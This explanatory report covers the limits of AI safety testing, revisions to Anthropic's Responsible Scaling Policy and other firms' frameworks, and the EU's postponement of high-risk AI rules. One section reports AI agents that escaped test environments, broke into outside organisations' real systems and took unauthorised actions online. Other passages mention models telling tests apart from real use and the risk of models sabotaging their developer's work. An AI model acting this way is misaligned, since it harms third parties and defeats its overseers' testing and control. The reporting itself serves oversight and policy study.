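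OpenAI has published figures on how well its coding agents do in its own researchers' daily work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents finished, without human help, 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models.

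The agents had improved quickly, but they still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour assignments, while METR's longest time horizon was 27 hours. Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using a stricter success rate of 80%. Naam estimates that horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's.

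Those multiples are rough. Naam calculated the benchmark figures by converting scores on a different index into METR-style horizons. OpenAI points out that its researchers choose what to give their agents and may have assigned harder work as the agents improved. Some of the assignments may also have been impossible for anyone. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference, and the most likely explanation is that real assignments are messier than test tasks.

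Here the tests made models look more useful than they were in ordinary work. A safety test may instead make a model look less useful than it is to a determined criminal, who can pick the one task it does well and ignore the rest. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test may not continue after release.

### Test environments that leaked

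Testing a model's hacking skills safely requires a closed environment, where the model can attack practice targets without reaching anyone else's computers. In 2026, several environments used for these tests turned out not to be closed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

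Anthropic was slow to discover the incidents. It found three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts and announced them on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material to send to METR, and they included an incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

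On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and counts at least 80 occasions on which its agents escaped their test environments, EconoTimes reports.

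Containment was inadequate in these incidents, but there is some disagreement about whether that was the only cause. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender blame poor security, and argue in *「超知能」近づく？* (2026; roughly, "Is 'superintelligence' getting closer?") that talk of runaway models lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. Anthropic accepts that its operational security failed but also blames the models' behaviour, including their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

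This weakens the evidence from such tests. A report on a cyber evaluation typically describes the environment, and readers have to assume the description is accurate. In Anthropic's case, the description was wrong for months without the company noticing. An auditor could have read the test plan, found it sensible and still not known that the model was online.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Even a valid test in a sealed environment can only rule out failures that are fairly common. The customer-service company's 30,000 clean conversations, which supported a limit of 1 in 10,000, are one case of a general rule. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% limit is the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

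(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that.

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. That may be good enough for a tool that suggests film titles. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each had one conversation a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 7 million failures a week. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

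Suppose a developer claims that its model fails at most once in a million conversations. To support this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total, with no further failures. At one minute per conversation, reading 3 million transcripts would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

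The developer would have to use an AI system to grade the answers, and its false alarms could far outnumber the real failures. Kelly and colleagues used one AI model to grade answers and another to check the failures. The second model flagged about 0.3% of all answers as ones that might have been marked wrong unfairly. At that rate, 3 million trials would produce about 9,000 false alarms, and the developer would have to find perhaps two or three real failures among them. A grader that missed real failures would be worse, because the results would show no sign of a problem.

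Anthropic's incidents were rare enough that a small test would probably have missed them. The first three occurred in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). If each run carried that risk independently, a batch of 300 would have had a 99% chance of containing no incidents, and a tester would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

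The runs were not independent, though, because the same configuration mistake caused all the incidents. Ordinary tests have a similar weakness. A tester might reach 300 trials by running 30 prompts ten times each. If the model responds to a given prompt the same way every time, the test effectively contains 30 trials, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%. Models vary somewhat from one try to the next, so the true figure usually lies in between. In Kelly and colleagues' data, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

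Attackers undermine the other assumption, that the trials resemble a random sample of real use. An attacker who finds a prompt that makes an agent reveal private data can reuse it and post it online for others. The failure rate then depends on how many people are attacking the system and how skilled they are, which no number of ordinary conversations can measure. Red teams are better at finding such prompts, but they search for failures instead of sampling at random, so their results can't show how often the system will fail in public use either.

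### Which claims the tests support

| Claim | Support from tests | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | Good | One real success is enough, if someone has ruled out cheating |
| The system has this flaw | Good | Others can reproduce the failure |
| Model A beats model B on these tasks | Good | Both face the same questions, so a large gap is hard to explain away |
| Models are improving quickly | Partial | The trend holds up well, but mainly for work with checkable answers |
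| The system fails in under 1% of ordinary conversations | Partial | A few hundred trials are enough only if they are independent and typical |
| An update has fixed a known flaw | Partial | The old prompts no longer work, but reworded ones might |
| The model can't do this task | Partial | The claim is only as good as the effort to elicit the ability |
| The system fails less than once in a million times | None in practice | It would take about 3 million clean trials and almost perfect marking |
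| Nobody will get past the safeguards | None | Attackers choose their own prompts and keep trying |

Test scores can't always be used to rank models. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is far larger than the margin of error. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.9% and 85.8%, which is too close to rank them because each score has a margin of error of more than five percentage points.

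Tests are most useful to a safety standard when they reveal a dangerous ability. If a model guides testers through a dangerous procedure and experts confirm that the steps are correct, the developer knows the model has the ability and can add safeguards before release, without knowing the exact failure rate or whether the test is typical of everyday use. Most of the weaknesses above matter much more when the model fails to complete the dangerous task and the developer wants to treat that as proof of safety.

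Testers can strengthen a claim that a model lacks an ability by reporting the prompts, tools and thinking time they gave it, how many attempts they allowed, and whether the score was still improving with more effort when they stopped. If ten specialists spent a month on a model and their results levelled off after the first week, their failure to find the ability is stronger evidence than a single tester's failure in one afternoon. Nobody has worked out how to turn such a record into a probability that the model is safe, so someone still has to judge whether the effort was enough.

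## What do firms do when a test gives no clear answer?

When frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, they expected tests to show when a model had become dangerous. Several have since had to decide what to do with a model when they could neither confirm nor rule out that it was dangerous. Anthropic, which has documented its handling of this problem in unusual detail, first added safeguards and later withdrew a promise to pause development.

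### If-then commitments

Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments, which specify a capability threshold, a test for it and the safeguard required if a model reaches that threshold. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree that a model able to help build a biological weapon needs tighter protection, and developers don't have to pay for safeguards before they need them.

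Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models those levels would cover. It had also hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act.

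The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the stricter safeguards were in place. A model that does well on every quick test but that nobody has shown to be dangerous fits neither description. If the company treats such a model as safe, it may release a dangerous product, but if it treats the model as dangerous, it may pay for safeguards it doesn't need or, at worst, stop work for no reason.

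The 2023 policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give a warning before a model came within about a sixfold increase in scale of the threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that by October 2024 it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin. It had relied on rough predictions because its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence.

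### The promise to pause

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could comply with its own safety procedures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic could at first loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, a broader exception let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government.

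### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

The policy's first hard case came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, because a model that can answer exam questions about viruses may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

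To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

Acting as if the threshold had been crossed was a sensible choice here because Anthropic could, by its own account, run the safeguards at reasonable cost. These included tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers than it otherwise might have.

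Later levels looked much harder to meet. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. If tests of a future model were as unclear as the biology tests, Anthropic could have to stop work under the same precaution because of a danger it couldn't demonstrate to anyone else.

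### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached that point. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them: "The science of model evaluation isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers." This uncertainty also left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone.

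Competition was the other reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

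Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes maintaining ASL-3 protections. The second includes security against theft by most states, which Anthropic doesn't commit to alone.

Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the pause. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal is to find ways around its safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

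Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably, partly because of the incentive the old policy created. Under that policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered enormous costs or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. When test evidence is ambiguous, a company can easily give in to such an incentive without lying. A company that can admit to a high risk without having to stop has less reason to play it down.

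But the admission may have little effect. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the release would not cause the same reaction. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have promised more without giving up much, for example by requiring board approval for releases above a certain capability level. They also worry that competitors will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the added transparency.

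### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz says Anthropic's policy was binding and that people relied on it. Much of the evidence is what employees said. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen times when employees called the policy binding.

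Defenders point out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake because nobody knew enough to choose them well. Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the lines were and never said they couldn't move. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. He adds that the old exception applied when a competitor crossed a threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross one first.

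The two sides disagree more about how much trust Anthropic lost through the decision than about the decision itself. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz would also rather Anthropic withdraw the promise openly than break it quietly just before a release.

"Broken promise" seems a fair description judging by what some employees led people to expect, but less so judging by the written policy, which had an exception and could be changed. Few people read the exception, though, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the commitment was binding. Other firms' if-then commitments deserve the same caution, because a company that can rewrite its policy can remove a condition before it becomes burdensome.

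Mowshowitz had doubted the replacement reports. After the August 2026 Risk Report, he admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It clarified that it could still pause if it saw fit, and it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current on 2 December.

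One threshold in that version concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also do so if it comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the old pace, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and the speedup seems likely to bring further acceleration. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice that pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

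Whether Anthropic had reached this pace was a close call. Its August Risk Report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. AI progress probably can't be measured accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards "not yet". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by a METR employee, concludes from later evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

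In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the first version, filed two weeks earlier, it had warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. In a revision on 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the conclusion in the 10 November filing, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

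There is a good argument for treating a firm's expectations as grounds for safeguards, because by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished and safeguards based on those results will come too late. But outsiders can examine a measurement more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that it redacted forecasts METR had seen. The forecast also appeared in a document for investors, who see faster research as a selling point as well as a warning.

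Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and Risk Reports on this work, reviewed by at least one independent expert. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

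In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants development to slow down and proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

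### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle unclear results

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each type of danger, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI starts with automated tests that are quick to repeat. If the scores are high enough to cause concern, it can follow up with slower "deep dives", such as trials with human participants. An internal group of safety staff then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology, although it said it had no definitive proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

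The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below each "critical capability level". A model reaches the threshold when it might cross the critical level before the next round of tests. An alert leads to closer assessment and a plan for safeguards. DeepMind can therefore act before deciding that a model is dangerous, though it still has to decide where to set the threshold.

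All three companies now handle biological weapons risk in much the same way. If they can't rule out the danger, they add safeguards and release the model. All three have also kept the option of responding to competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. DeepMind stresses that its measures will have limited value unless other developers adopt similar ones.

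### Four ways to act on an unclear result

When a test gives no clear answer, a firm can assume the danger is present, look for a better proxy, argue its case in writing or change the threshold. Firms often combine these responses, and can use any of them honestly or to evade the standard.

Assuming the danger is present protects the public best if the test has missed something. But the firm pays for the safeguards, and legitimate users are affected too, since a filter that blocks help with pathogens will sometimes block a vaccine researcher. Firms are therefore tempted to be cautious only where it is easy, and to announce a safeguard without checking that it works everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in a safeguard's coverage. For eleven months, the filters Anthropic had adopted as a precaution were missing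 from exchanges with its contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in the August Risk Report.

Firms can use proxy tests, replacing a question they can't answer with one they can. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so testers might measure how well a model explains laboratory methods or helps with a harmless virus. Quick proxies stop being informative as models improve, and good ones can take so long that the model is out of date before they finish. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had become too easy by the summer. A firm can also choose a proxy because it gives a convenient answer. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with others before updating the policy. It believed the new tasks were a stronger test, and it may well have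 been right, but an outsider would have had to take its word for that.

A written case combines several kinds of evidence, such as test scores, experience with earlier models and the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic turned to a written case in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling out this ability was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

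Such reports take experts a lot of time to write and read. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, and a company can make a weak argument look thorough at that length. The report's section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) builds its argument from eight main claims, most of them short statements about likelihood or the level of risk. One main claim and some of the sub-claims that support the others go no further than "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely". A company can also reach the right conclusion without adequately supporting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agrees that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but finds the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

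Firms sometimes need to change a threshold, because people who write a definition years ahead will get some of it wrong. But outsiders then find it hard to tell whether a model is still safely below the threshold or the threshold has moved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that it was struggling to rule out the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, about compressing two years of AI progress into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to produce a detailed case for safety at the lower threshold. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, since the company was rewriting the whole policy for other reasons, but a company trying to avoid the threshold could have done the same.

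Even clarifying a threshold can greatly change when a firm crosses it. Readers could take version 3.0 to mean a doubling either of AI progress or of researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic confirmed that it meant progress. Cotra explains why doubling progress takes much more than doubling productivity. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of researchers' productivity, which must therefore rise 4 to 9 times (2² to 3²). Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. If the threshold had meant productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it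 much earlier.

A firm could answer some of this suspicion by applying both the old and new definitions to its current models for about a year after any change. If a model crossed the threshold under the old definition but not the new one, the firm would have to explain why the old definition was wrong.

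## Why did the European Union postpone its rules for high-risk AI?

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI mainly because the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow weren't ready. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy when the available tests fell short of what it required, but the EU had to pass a new law to delay its rules. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

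### What a harmonised standard gives a firm

Since 1985, the EU has left the technical detail of many product laws to standards bodies. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't tell from this how to measure accuracy, or whether 90% would be enough. It needs a standard that defines at least the method of measurement.

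If the company follows a cited standard, its software gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that an authority that thinks the software breaks the law then has to prove it. Without the standard, the company has to make its own case that the software's accuracy is appropriate, and it can't know in advance whether an authority will agree.

For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a missing standard can also prevent a provider from assessing its own system. Article 43 allows self-assessment if the provider has applied harmonised standards. If no such standards exist and the Commission hasn't issued its own specifications, the provider must go to a "notified body", an outside assessor approved by a national authority. The EU was also late in setting up the system of notified bodies.

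### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the drafters started work while the Act's text was still changing. According to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the first deadline was April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

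The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, is responsible for the standards. Its experts draft each standard in working groups and send it out for a public consultation called an enquiry. The national standards bodies normally hold a formal vote on the revised text before publication. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to shorten this process, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a standard went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.

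Both measures save time by giving fewer people a chance to change the text. If the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version, so a standard could gain legal effect with a fault that someone had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft, the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and the measures were temporary.

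Trade unions already felt that they had little influence. According to slides on the European Trade Union Confederation's experience, shown at a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event in January, only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, and the unions' right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". These complaints are about the whole system, but a smaller drafting group probably makes the problem worse.

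### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It proposed that the high-risk rules start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other forms of support were available. Without that confirmation, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a compromise in May 2026. As A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, they replaced the link to readiness with fixed dates. These are the latest dates that the Commission's version would have allowed:

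| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, dates the final adoption by the Parliament and ministers to June 2026, while Marcelin gives 29 May. The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It attributes the postponement to late standards and alternative guidance, and to member states' delay in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

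### The first standard covers management

EN 18286:2026 is the first of the requested standards to be finished. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. They held a formal vote first, though they might have been able to skip it under the October measures. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

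EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the policies, procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI. It applies to providers in any sector. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17 of the AI Act. Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping, among other things, and to assign responsibility for them.

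Nearly all of these are process requirements. Article 17 requires the company with the hiring software to set out which tests it will run before, during and after development, and how often, but sets no score that the software must reach. CEN and CENELEC leave risk management, cybersecurity and logging to other standards and describe EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks, though they also write that it "changes everything". A company that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity for its management system but not for the accuracy of its software.

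### The standards still missing

According to Marcelin, EN 18286 was still the only one that CEN and CENELEC had published as a harmonised standard by 21 October 2026. The table below shows the stages in July, taken from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

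| Subject | Draft | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry finished; experts working through comments before a new vote |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In enquiry until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In enquiry until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In enquiry until 20 August |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
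| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and -3 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The Commission also asked for specifications on accuracy and robustness in general. Portail Qualité's list of major European projects has no draft with "robustness" in its title, and its only draft on measuring accuracy is for computer vision. ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard for evaluating the accuracy of language systems, is in development, but it won't give the presumption of conformity unless the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

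The quality management standard took just under a year to go from the start of its enquiry, in late 2025, to citation. At that pace, a draft that entered enquiry in September 2026 would be cited in about August 2027. Companies would then have about four months to apply it before December, or less if the draft needed a second round.

Developers of general-purpose models are further from having a harmonised standard. Marcelin reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for them. The Commission points them to the code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

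### Why the work ran late

The need for consensus slows every standard down, but it explains only part of this delay. JTC 21 has to reconcile the views of national bodies from 34 countries, answer public comments and then satisfy the Commission. The Commission knew this when it set the first deadline, and the procedure accounts only for the time a draft spends in consultation and voting. In October 2025, two and a half years after the request, several drafts weren't ready for consultation.

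A shortage of experts explains more of that delay. CEN and CENELEC say JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, but it seems to lack people with the time and skill to finish a draft. That would explain why the rescue plan relied on a few who were already active. Employers or grants have to pay for the experts' time. The European Commission gives the trade unions an average of €366,000 a year for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part.

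The task was unusual because product standards traditionally deal with physical safety, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. The European bodies couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, because the Commission found that its concept of risk differs fundamentally from the Act's. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) records that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. These decisions probably slowed the work. There is less evidence that open disputes over rights delayed it, although the drafts on bias and data were among the last to reach an enquiry.

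The lack of agreed measurements probably hurt the standards on accuracy and robustness most. Article 15 of the AI Act reflects this gap by requiring the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring both. To get a standard cited, the drafters must also satisfy a checklist that calls for reproducible tests to demonstrate compliance objectively and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

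The maker of the hiring software could count how often the software picks the same applicants as the company's past managers. But if those managers were biased, a high score would mean the software had learned their bias. The maker could instead check how well the chosen applicants performed in the job, but it would never find out how the rejected applicants would have done. A standard that prescribed either measure would give reproducible results, but they might not measure what the law is meant to ensure.

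Researchers have compared image-recognition systems on shared datasets for many years, and the draft standard for evaluating them was ahead of the one on risk management. This suggests that experts can write a measurement standard fairly quickly when their field already agrees on what to measure. But immature tests can't fully explain the delay, because the logging standard, which mostly concerns what a system should record, was also late.

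### Was the delay justified?

If the rules had applied in August 2026, each company would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant. Authorities in 27 countries, some of which hadn't yet set theirs up, could have judged the answer differently. A large company could have paid lawyers to prepare a defence, while a small one might have kept its product off the market or ignored the law and hoped nobody checked. The Parliament and the Council argue that the costs had grown too high to keep the original date.

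But the Act can be binding without standards. A company can keep logs, document its system and appoint a person to oversee it without waiting for JTC 21. Job applicants and borrowers now have to wait another 16 months for those protections. Some will wait much longer because of a grace period in the Act, and the postponement gives companies more time to qualify for it. If a company puts a system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

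The EU could also have used Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance. Its reluctance is understandable, because Commission officials would have faced the same measurement problems with less help from industry. Specifications for logging or documentation would have been easier to write.

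A short delay to the accuracy and robustness requirements was reasonable, but the case for postponing everything together is weaker. Companies can now get the presumption of conformity for their quality management systems, but Article 17 doesn't require them to have such a system until December 2027. The Parliament and the Council could have started the process requirements earlier and given the measurement standards more time. Splitting the deadlines would have been less tidy, because a quality management system has to include risk management, and the risk management standard is unfinished.

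They were probably right to reject the Commission's proposal to tie the rules' start date to the standards. Companies subject to the rules also help write the standards, so they could have delayed the rules by working slowly, at least until the final deadline. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but they could arrive before the standards are ready. The EU would then have to either enforce rules it has already called too costly to apply without standards or postpone them again.

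### Who is in the room

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much influence companies have in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large firms dominated the work. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes to be made public.

The European Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge. It cited a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But an independent consultant may have a technology company as a client, so the questionnaire doesn't settle how many experts have ties to industry. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the membership list on the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

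The two sides also disagree about the law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited. It also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court hadn't ruled either way on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

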